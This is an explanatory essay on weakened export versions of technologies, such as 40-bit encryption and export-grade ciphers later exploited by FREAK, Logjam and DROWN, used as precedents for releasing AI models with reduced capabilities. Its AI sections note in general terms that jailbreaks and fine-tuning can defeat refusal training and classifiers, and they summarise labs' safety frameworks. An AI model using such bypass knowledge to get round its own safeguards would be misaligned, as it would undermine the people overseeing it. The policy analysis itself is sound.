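# Weakened export versions of technologies as precedents for releasing AI models with reduced capabilities

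## What weakened versions are and why they are made

A weakened version of a technology is a product or service that its maker deliberately makes less capable so that it can be released more widely. The full version is reserved for a narrower group, such as domestic customers, the armed forces or users whom the maker has vetted. In the 1990s, American firms exported software with 40-bit encryption keys and kept longer keys for domestic customers. From 1990 to 2000, the United States added a deliberate error to the civilian signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a practice called Selective Availability. More recently, the chip designer Nvidia made processors for China, such as the A800, to stay within American limits on computing hardware. Some AI developers now similarly remove or block the abilities that worry them most before releasing a model to the public.

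Those who control a technology that is both useful and dangerous can release a weakened version instead of having to choose between releasing the full version and holding it back. The weakened version is meant to provide most of the benefit with a fraction of the danger. How well it does so depends a good deal on how the maker weakens it.

### Three ways to weaken a technology

One way to weaken a product is to build the limit into it. Exported software with short keys, for example, could not encrypt any more strongly. The maker cannot easily tighten or lift such a limit on copies it has already sold, so a mistaken limit remains for as long as people use those copies.

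An owner that still runs a service can instead degrade the service. Under Selective Availability, a working civilian GPS receiver could still give a poor position because the error was in the signal. The owner can increase, reduce or remove such an error for everyone at once, without anyone having to buy new equipment.

The maker can also leave the full capability in place and block access to part of it. The main AI example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of a less restricted model called Mythos 5. The maker can lift the block for people it trusts without building anything new, but anyone who defeats the block also gets the blocked capability.

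Products do not always fit one description. For example, a chip maker may switch off part of a finished chip. Whether this is a built-in limit or a block depends on whether a buyer can switch that part back on.

### Export controls and thresholds

Several of the precedents began with an export control, a legal rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes to certain countries or foreign nationals. Officials can seldom know what a foreign buyer will do with a purchase, so they often set a technical threshold above which the restriction applies. For encryption the threshold was based on key length, and for chips it has been based on computing speed, among other things. Below the threshold, the exporter needs no licence or can get one with little trouble.

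These numbers are proxies for things that are harder to measure. A government wants to know whether it will still be able to read foreign messages, or whether a foreign laboratory could train a powerful AI model. It writes its rules in terms of key lengths and operations per second because an exporter can find those on a specification sheet.

A manufacturer that loses customers whenever it lowers a product's quality has good reason to lower it only as far as the law requires, so products cluster just below the legal threshold. It also has reason to reduce only what the rule measures. This is legal, because the government has chosen to permit products below the threshold, but it means that the real gap between the weakened and full versions depends on how well the rule's drafters chose what to measure.

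The gap also changes over time. Computers may be able to break a key length that was secure a decade earlier, and a chip that was nearly the best available when it went on sale falls further behind with each new generation. A fixed threshold can therefore become too lax or too strict.

### Weakening for profit

Companies also weaken products when no government asks them to and nobody is in danger. Economists call the result a damaged good. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) points to many cases in which manufacturers intentionally damage part of their output in order to price discriminate, which means charging different customers different prices for nearly the same thing. For example, *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes how Sharp Electronics offered two DVD players with different features and made the lesser one by hiding a control. This let Sharp keep the savings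 of large-scale manufacture while selling both a better and a worse model.

A firm can sometimes earn more by selling a weakened version of its product alongside the full one. In a made-up example, a firm can copy a program at no cost and has 100 business customers who would each pay up to $100 and 100 households who would each pay up to $40. If it sells only one version, its best price is $100. Only the businesses buy, and it takes in $10,000, compared with $8,000 at a price of $40. The firm then adds a second version that lacks some features businesses need. Households value this version at $30 and businesses value it at $35. The firm sells it for $29 and lowers the price of the full version to $93, which is enough to keep the businesses from switching. It now takes in $12,200. The businesses pay less than before, and the households get a program they previously went without.

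Everybody gains in this example, and Deneckere and McAfee concluded that damaging goods may produce a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. But it can also leave some buyers worse off. If there were 200 households instead of 100, the firm's best single price would be $40, and everyone would get the full program. Disabling features would then let the firm raise the price for businesses from $40 to $93 and move households to a worse product.

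McAfee also worked out when the strategy is profitable. Selling the damaged product is not profitable if every customer values it at the same share of the full one. In the made-up example, households value the cut-down program at three quarters of the full version ($30 out of $40). If businesses did too, they would value it at $75, and the firm would have to cut the price of the full version to about $53 to stop them from buying the $29 one. Its revenue would fall to $8,200, less than it earned with one version. For the strategy to be profitable, the damage has to reduce the product's value mainly for the customers the firm wants to charge more.

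Weakening for security has to meet much the same condition. A limit is worth having if it greatly reduces the product's usefulness to hostile users but only slightly reduces it for ordinary ones. The economics is also a reason for caution about motives. A company that sells a restricted product to the public and a fuller one to selected customers may be guarding against misuse or doing what Sharp did, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

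### Removing a capability and blocking it

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen examples.

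A developer can remove a capability by limiting what the model knows. It can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data (data removal), or train the finished model to lose particular knowledge (unlearning). Someone who obtains the weights then needs suitable data, computing power and some skill to put the knowledge back. Removal is a matter of degree, because a model may still work out part of what it never read from related subjects, or use documents that a user supplies.

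Blocking leaves the knowledge in the model. The developer either trains the model to refuse certain requests or runs a safety classifier beside it, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and stops or reroutes them. People get around these safeguards with prompting methods called jailbreaks. Refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to requests and leaves its knowledge largely intact, but it is easy to mistake for removal because both change the model's weights.

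The distinction between blocking a capability and removing it matters most once a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the classifier and fine-tune the refusals away, so a developer of open-weight models that wants to withhold a capability has little choice but to remove it. A company that hosts its own model can do either. Blocking lets it make exceptions for customers it has vetted, such as biologists or security researchers, an arrangement known as trusted access. To give them a capability it had removed, the company would have to train a second model.

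### What the AI companies' frameworks provide

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks in which they set capability thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches one. Under these frameworks, unlike under export controls, the company chooses the threshold, does most of the measuring and decides what follows. A company whose model reaches a threshold can withhold it or release it with safeguards. It could also release a reduced variant that stays below the threshold, which would be the closest match to weakened export versions of older technologies.

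Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, does not provide for a reduced variant of that kind. One of its thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users, and to test continually for jailbreaks. These safeguards block access to a capability that the model still has in full. Anthropic had outlined the design in October 2024. Classifiers would score an answer while the model was still producing it, and the company would vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use before adjusting the safeguards for them.

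OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states, in its list of changes from the previous version, that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". The framework sets two levels of threshold, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

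OpenAI nonetheless includes removing knowledge among the safeguards it might use. An appendix lists unlearning and filtering training data, both meant to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge, alongside refusal training. Monitoring and blocking unsafe requests come under a separate heading, as does trust-based access. With trust-based access, OpenAI might reserve higher capabilities for trusted actors and vary who may fine-tune a model or receive its weights. This is the closest the document comes to describing a full version and a weakened version side by side.

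OpenAI also has a testing rule that distinguishes removing a capability from blocking its use. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, it tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and it may fine-tune the model first if it intends to release the weights. A model that could help with an attack but refuses to is therefore counted as fully capable of helping, and only removing the capability could lower its measured level. No equivalent rule was necessary for 1990s export controls, because the length of an encryption key doesn't depend on how it is tested.

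The third large developer, Google DeepMind (2025), sets Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework and applies safety and security measures before a model reaches those levels. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

In practice, OpenAI has tended to put safeguards around a capable model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards. The rules are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was already preparing another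 version of its framework.

A company may still withhold a model if it judges a weakened release insufficient, even when it has the means to make one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. He was not calling for a halt to research, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping AI development as both infeasible and undesirable.

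Competition can also lead a company to relax its threshold. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic does not promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry if others do not. Governments that restrict exports face a similar problem when a foreign supplier sells what they forbid.

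### Four questions for every case

Encryption, satellite signals, chips and AI models have little in common technically, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. How large was the gap between the weakened and the full version? The useful measure is the difference on the task that the government or company was worried about, which can be much smaller or larger than the difference on the specification sheet.
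2. How long did the limit hold? It may end because someone breaks it, because a rival offers something better, or because its owner gives it up. A limit that lasted only a few years may still have done its work if a few years were all that its owner needed.
3. What did a bypass cost? The answer includes money, time, equipment and skill, and also whether the next person had to pay again. A method that one expert finds and everyone else can copy is far cheaper than its discovery suggests.
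4. What harm did the weakening do to legitimate users? Some of them lose accuracy, privacy or useful answers at once. Others may suffer later, if the weak version stays in use after the reason for it has gone.

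## 40-bit encryption in exported software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, American law treated encryption products as munitions, and a company that wanted to sell one abroad usually needed a State Department licence for a named customer. The department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) on these licences. The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the American government and wanted to keep reading them. Companies could sell encryption of any strength within the United States. But by the early 1990s American software firms made more than half their sales abroad, so a product they could not export was often not worth making.

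### The agreement of 1992

After Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free the export of all commercially available encryption programs, the NSA accepted a compromise, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. The Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, concluded the deal on 17 July 1992. Mass-market software would get easy export approval if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher (encryption method) with a key of at most 40 bits. RSA Data Security, a Californian company, owned both ciphers and kept their designs secret. Industry representatives could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules.

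A product that qualified moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. After one government review, the company could sell it almost anywhere. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of encryption policy written for Congress, the software had to meet the limit on key length and also stop users and other programs from altering its encryption. It also had to limit the public-key step, in which two computers agree on a key, to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones to give the same protection.) The State Department checked each product by sending the company test data and a key, and comparing the encrypted result with the right answer.

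The Research Council's committee found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would allow the export of only those ciphers it could easily break. In *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel quoted a critic at Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility who said the new products would give users "a false sense of security".

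### How much protection 40 bits gave

A key is a number written in binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone without the key can try them all, which is called a brute-force search. If 100 machines each test a million keys a second, they can try every key in about three hours, and on average they will find the right one halfway through.

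The American government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key. There are 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so the same 100 machines would need about 23 years to try them all. For a 128-bit key they would need about 10^23 years, so buying more or faster computers would not help. These figures assume that the cipher has no flaw that allows a faster attack.

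Computers in 1992 were much slower than the ones in this example. Garfinkel reported an estimate that a machine performing 100 million instructions a second would take a year to break one 40-bit message. An executive at the computer maker NeXT thought a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau (2000) later wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer of 1992 could have done it in about a month. This seems too fast, since the same task took about 120 workstations eight days in 1995. Still, everyone agreed that a 40-bit key would stop a casual snoop but not a company or government determined to read a particular message.

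The NSA did not get everything it wanted either. Diffie and Landau point out that an agency intercepting traffic in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. If only a few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting. But if even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency could not have sorted the traffic quickly enough, although it could have broken any one message.

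In January 1996, when the export limit was still 40 bits, Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and four other specialists recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to stay secure for 20 years. The higher figure allowed for faster computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a key effectively loses one bit of protection in that time, or about 13 bits in 20 years.

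### Netscape's two editions

Netscape made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s and devised the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. It released the browser in two editions with different encryption strengths. The edition sold in boxes in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit RC4, and did so by default with an American server. Netscape limited the free edition to 40 bits because foreigners could download it from the internet. In the version of SSL then in use, the free edition generated a 128-bit key but sent 88 bits of it unencrypted, which left 40 for an eavesdropper to find.

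The limit was meant for foreign users, but many Americans ended up with it too. The National Research Council found that even inside the United States, the weak edition was much more widely used than the strong one, because downloading the weak edition was much more convenient than buying the strong one in a box. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council's committee expected that many would not.

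Other companies made only one version and kept it weak enough to export. Writing a second version with a longer key cost little, but supporting and marketing two versions for years cost much more. Diffie and Landau add that foreign customers could see from a stronger domestic edition that they were getting second best. A second version was worth the trouble only for companies with strong domestic demand for security, which few had in the mid-1990s.

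The harm to users is hard to measure because victims seldom know that someone has read their messages. The Research Council heard of one case in which intruders at a multinational company's customer support offices in China apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily qualify for the stronger products that the U.S. government licensed for American-controlled firms.

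### Breaking the keys in public

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, posted a recording of a secure Netscape session containing a made-up name and address, and challenged readers to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, found the key in eight days after searching just over half of the possible keys. A team spread across Britain, Australia and Sweden had found it about two hours earlier. RSA Data Security later ran its own contests with cash prizes. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* collects the results of most of these efforts.

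| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers (Doligez) | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Machines run by about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle machines at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
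| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours |

These people all found the keys by trying one after another, which everybody knew was possible, using equipment that many universities and companies already owned. None of them found a fault in the ciphers. The 1997 winner, a Berkeley graduate student, described his method in *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (Goldberg, 1997). His machines tested 100 billion keys an hour. He was a little lucky to finish in three and a half hours, since trying every key would have taken about eleven.

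After the first break, Netscape estimated that decrypting one session took at least $10,000 of computing time. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the January 1996 search on a single machine, whose maker estimated the cost of the search at $584. Either sum was a lot for a thief to spend on one credit card number, though little for a spy. Each session had a new key, so the attacker had to pay again for every session. 40-bit encryption therefore still gave ordinary shoppers some protection after 1995, though less every year. It gave much less protection to a company whose messages were worth thousands of dollars to a competitor.

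In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, broke DES, the next step up from 40-bit encryption, with a single machine. EFF built it to rebut official claims that decrypting one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. EFF reported that the machine tested 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, it would find any 56-bit key within nine and a half days and search every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Earlier contestants had broken DES with thousands of volunteers' computers, an effort that Diffie observed nobody could conceal or use against real secrets. EFF's machine could be used for both purposes, and its builders published the complete design.

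### Ways round the limit

Foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could buy it from suppliers outside the United States. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

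Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group opposed to the controls, paid for part of that survey. A count of products also overstates what buyers could use. The National Research Council had examined brochures from an earlier edition of the same list and found many weak designs. One Danish product used DES but built its key from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26^8 possible keys, or about 209 billion, a fifth as many as a 40-bit key allows. Most foreign products were also separate security programs, which people use less than encryption built into a browser or word processor. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council committee added that American products were not necessarily more secure, so the two studies disagree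 less about quality than they first appear to.

Free software was harder to control. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not challenge the book. It had already told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source of a later version of PGP and produced an international edition without breaking the export rules. Anyone could then copy it for free,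 whereas breaking 40-bit encryption took a new key search for every message.

The government allowed exports of encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking or money transactions, because it considered the world's financial system worth protecting. It also generally licensed strong products for banks' internal communications. This early form of trusted access worked reasonably well while banks mainly exchanged messages with each other, but poorly once they wanted to serve customers over the web, because customers used ordinary browsers, which didn't count as banking products. According to a government advisory panel quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, the German company Brokat built its business by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market.

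In 1997 the government let Netscape and Microsoft export browsers that switched to 128-bit encryption when they connected to a bank with a special certificate. The limit had previously been built into exported browsers, but these copies contained the strong encryption and a check that kept it off for other servers. Users could remove that block with Fortify, a free program from Australia that patched exported Netscape browsers to use 128 bits with any server that supported it. The 1992 conditions had tried to rule out this kind of tampering, but a company can do little to protect a program on someone else's computer.

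### The Lotus Notes compromise

Lotus found another way to give foreign customers more than 40 bits. In January 1996 it announced an international edition of Notes, its email and document-sharing program for large organisations, with 64-bit keys, the same length as in the North American edition. The program encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to the message. The NSA then had to search for only the other 40 bits. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which took 2^24, or about 17 million, times as much work. The 100 machines in the earlier example would need up to three hours to search 40 bits and nearly 6,000 years to search 64.

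This limit was much better targeted than a short key. It left foreign users as well protected as Americans against thieves and competitors, and exposed them only to the NSA, which had insisted on the weakness. But the NSA was one of the eavesdroppers that many customers abroad, above all governments, most wanted to keep out. The design also depended on the NSA keeping its private key secret, because anyone who stole it could have reduced every international Notes message to 40-bit strength.

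### The rules from 1996 to 2000

The Clinton administration tried for several years to allow longer encryption keys in exchange for guaranteed government access. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit key and gave the government a copy, but hardly anyone wanted it. In 1995 it offered to ease export controls on software with 64-bit keys if an approved third party held copies of the keys, but industry disliked this too.

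At the end of 1996 the administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. It also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. In September 1998 it dropped that requirement. Under the new terms, listed in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, companies could export 56-bit products after a single technical review to anywhere except seven countries that the State Department listed as supporters of terrorism. EFF had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours two months earlier. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

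The government loosened the 40-bit limit after about four and a half years and abandoned it after a little over six. The National Research Council had urged a more flexible rule in 1996. Tech Monitor reported that the council's committee wanted 56-bit DES freed for export immediately and the threshold raised periodically as technology advanced. The twice-yearly talks promised in 1992 could have been used to raise the limit, but it stayed at 40 bits while volunteers cut the time needed to break 40-bit encryption from eight days to a few hours.

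On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would largely stop using key length to decide which encryption products could be exported. The rules that followed on 14 January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a review of up to 30 days, though the government could ask for more time. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the Commerce Department. Sales to foreign governments were still restricted, as were products for protecting national communications networks, which are the NSA's main targets. The government no longer used strength to separate civilian from military encryption and looked mainly at who was buying it and for what purpose. Many web servers continued to accept the old export-grade ciphers, which let researchers attack supposedly secure connections as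 late as 2015 and 2016 using the FREAK, Logjam and DROWN methods.

### Why the government gave up

Participants and historians have offered several explanations for why the government relaxed its export controls. Harris (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, gave most of the credit to Daniel Bernstein. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code online, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not require a licence for it. He won in a district court in 1996 and before an appeals panel in 1999. Harris thought the government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department to keep what control it could, but that transfer came more than two years before the appeal ruling. The case better explains the rules of January 2000, which freed the kind of code Bernstein wanted to publish. The government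 used those rules to have his case declared moot before a larger panel of judges could hear it.

Trei (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, replied that there were many causes but stressed the public breaks, in which he had taken part. He recalled that they made 40-bit products a "laughingstock" and gave engineers undeniable proof to show their managers. His memory of the details is unreliable. He said that the first break took three weeks on 300 PCs and that the move to 56 bits followed within months, when that move took more than a year. But the effect he describes is plausible, because buyers who could not judge a cipher could still understand a newspaper story about a student breaking one in an afternoon.

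Industry argued mostly that the controls would reduce sales. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) cites a 1998 projection by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range is wide because nobody knew how much of the software market depended on encryption. The Research Council reckoned that the affected market might be a few hundred million dollars a year of security products, or every product that could contain encryption. Kehl and colleagues write as advocates of strong encryption and give much of the credit to the coalition of companies and civil liberties groups that campaigned against the controls.

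Diffie and Landau put more weight on the internet and on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change. The internet made business customers want encryption, and open-source programs had no single manufacturer for officials to license. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheap commercial software and needed it to be secure. European governments had turned against American policy because of reports that the United States was intercepting commercial traffic.

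The breaks and the foreign products explain why 40 bits, and then 56, became impossible to defend, but not why the administration stopped using key length instead of raising the threshold to 64 or 90 bits. Congress seems to have decided the timing. A bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority but less than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Five committees had passed it and it was on its way to a vote when Gore made his announcement. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

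### What the limit achieved

The policy's defenders expected strong encryption to spread eventually. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to read foreign messages would inevitably decline, and that the controls were meant to slow the decline. The council's committee concluded that the controls had made a real difference. American companies dominated mass-market software and few foreign rivals built encryption into theirs, so limiting American products slowed the use of encryption everywhere.

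The committee also gave reasons for caution. Major powers made their own ciphers, some practically unbreakable, and American export rules could not restrict these. Encryption was rare abroad, as the defenders said, but it was also rare in the United States, where no law restricted it. So some of the delay must have come from a lack of interest in security, though the committee could not say how much.

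The defence is most convincing when it rests on weak defaults. Anyone who cared enough could get PGP or a foreign product, but most people use whatever comes with their software. As long as browsers and operating systems shipped with 40-bit encryption or none, most traffic stayed easy to read, including that of some people who interested the NSA. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judged that the broader policy of restricting encryption exports had worked for forty of its fifty years. They also thought that by the end officials valued the policy at least as much for its effect on the American market as for its effect abroad. The FBI, which wanted to be able to wiretap suspects at home, told the Research Council in 1995 that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

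## Weak export ciphers that stayed in use in web servers, phones and radios

The American rules of January 2000 did not require anyone to remove weak encryption from products that already contained it. Fifteen years later, researchers found ways to attack people with up-to-date browsers through the export-grade ciphers left in web servers. European standards bodies had also put weak ciphers into mobile phones and police radios without telling users how weak they were.

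### How a browser and a server choose a cipher

In 1999 Netscape's SSL protocol became Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects connections to web addresses that begin with "https". A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser sends the server a list of the ciphers it supports. The server picks one and sends back a certificate, which identifies the server and contains its long-term public key. The two computers then agree on a secret key for the session. Finally, each sends the other a check value calculated from the new key and all the earlier messages. If someone has altered a message on the way, the values do not match and the connection fails.

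A server that supports a weak cipher can put a connection at risk even when the browser and server share a stronger one. The two computers should settle on the strongest cipher they have in common, and a browser that refuses export ciphers should be safe with any server. But the final check is only as secure as the session key. An attacker between the browser and the server, such as someone running the wireless network in a café, can change the browser's request into a request for an export cipher. If the attacker can break the weak key before the handshake ends, they can also forge the check value, and neither side notices.

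Servers accepted export ciphers long after 2000 because some old software still depended on them, as Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explained in its 2015 post *FREAK Attack*. Adrian, in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, adds that server operators were usually advised to support every cipher for compatibility. Operators might have lost a few customers by switching one off, and keeping it seemed harmless.

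### FREAK

The export rules had limited public keys as well as session keys. Most websites used a public-key method called RSA, and a server with a long RSA key had to create a temporary 512-bit key for export connections. The server signed the temporary key with its long key to prove that the temporary key was genuine. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit key in 1999.

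By 2015 mainstream browsers no longer offered export RSA. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017, *A Messy State of the Union*) tested eight TLS libraries, the software that browsers and servers use for secure connections, by sending them messages in the wrong order. Several libraries accepted a temporary 512-bit key in the middle of an ordinary connection, because they still contained the code for handling export keys and did not prevent it from running at the wrong time.

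Web servers' continued support for export keys made possible the attack that researchers disclosed in March 2015 as FREAK, short for "factoring RSA export keys". The attacker asks the server for an export key and passes it on to a browser that asked for normal RSA. The browser verifies the genuine signature and uses the short key. Most browsers on phones and desktop computers were vulnerable.

Beurdouche and colleagues report an estimate that more than a quarter of all HTTPS servers still supported export RSA. According to CITP, about 12% of popular sites did, including the NSA's public website. Factoring one key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers reused the same temporary key for days, so an attacker had time to break it and then impersonate the site until the server changed the key.

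Server operators fixed the problem quickly once they knew about it. Adrian reports that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates supported export RSA on 3 March 2015, 6.5% a week later and 1.8% after a year. In the days after the disclosure, 18% of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from vulnerable software, though visitors to a page about FREAK are not a random sample. Some of these visitors were exposed even though they used Firefox, which did not have the flaw, probably because other software on their computers intercepted secure connections. The researchers confirmed that Avast's antivirus program did this.

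### Logjam and shared primes

Two months later a larger team announced Logjam, an attack on a different way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides use the same public prime number *p* and base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret, *b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, that of *g*^*ab*, which becomes the basis of the session key.

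Suppose *p* is 11 and *g* is 2. If the browser's secret is 3, it sends 8, because 2^3 is 8. If the server's secret is 6, it sends 9, because 2^6 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. The browser then calculates 9^3 and the server calculates 8^6, and both get a remainder of 3. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 9, and has to work out which power of 2 produced one of them, which is called finding a discrete logarithm.

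With such a small prime, the eavesdropper can write out the remainders of all the powers of 2 in order: 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The number 9 comes sixth, so the server's secret was 6. The list depends only on the prime and the base, so it also works for every later session that uses them.

Nobody could write out every logarithm for a 512-bit prime, but the best known method still does most of the work in advance. Its long first stage depends only on the prime and produces a database of logarithms. The short second stage uses the database to find the logarithm for one session. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent about a week on the first stage for each prime, equivalent to ten years on one processor core. After that, each session took a median of 70 seconds on a single server. Factoring one 512-bit RSA key took about four days on the same machine.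 By 2017, newer software and hardware had cut the first stage to about two days.

The long first stage would have protected most websites if each had used its own prime. But suitable primes are slow to generate, so most server software came with one built in. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of HTTPS sites supported the export version of Diffie-Hellman. Of these vulnerable sites, 82% used a single prime from the Apache web server, and another 10% used a second prime. With two weeks of computing, the team could attack more than 7% of all HTTPS sites among the top million domains.

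FREAK relied on a programming mistake, whereas Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The server signed its prime but not the name of the cipher it had chosen, so a browser that had asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman could not tell that a 512-bit prime came from an export connection. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes. Adrian and colleagues observe that the designers of the export version had meant only the NSA to be able to break keys of this size. After two decades of advances in computers and mathematics, a university could break them too.

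### DROWN

The last of the three attacks, DROWN, became public on 1 March 2016. It used SSL version 2, a protocol current for only about a year in the mid-1990s. Modern browsers would not use it, but Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found in *DROWN* that 17% of 36 million HTTPS servers still accepted it. In 1996, two cryptographers had already written that their attacks on the protocol would stop mattering once servers dropped it.

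A server often used the same RSA key for the old protocol and for modern TLS. The attacker records a modern session in which the browser encrypted a secret with that key, then sends altered copies of the encrypted secret to the server through the old protocol. The server's replies depend on what each copy decrypts to. These replies are encrypted too, but the export cipher keeps only 40 bits of its key secret, so the attacker can read them by trying every possible key. Each reply narrows down the original secret until the attacker can decrypt the modern session.

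This attack took more work than the others. To decrypt one session, the team had to record about 1,000 sessions, make about 40,000 connections to the server, and perform about 2^50 trial encryptions, the equivalent of a thousand full searches of 40-bit keys. The attack took less than eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. A faster version, which relied on bugs in OpenSSL, took under a minute on one processor core.

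One in three HTTPS servers was vulnerable, though only about half of them accepted the old protocol themselves. The rest shared a key with another service that did, such as a mail server. An operator could therefore configure a website correctly and still expose its visitors, who could not protect themselves by updating their browsers. Operators also fixed their servers more slowly than after FREAK. Adrian found that 28% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable on 26 March, down from 33% on the day of the disclosure.

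Together, the three attacks broke every component that the export rules had weakened: 512-bit RSA, 512-bit Diffie-Hellman and 40-bit session ciphers. All required the attacker to be able to intercept or record the victim's traffic, and there is no well-documented case of criminals using them. TLS also had serious flaws unrelated to exports. In the same tests that uncovered FREAK, Beurdouche and colleagues found that an attacker could impersonate any website to programs that used Java's TLS library. But the danger from export ciphers was avoidable, because their code existed only to satisfy rules that had ended in 2000.

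### A5/2 in GSM phones

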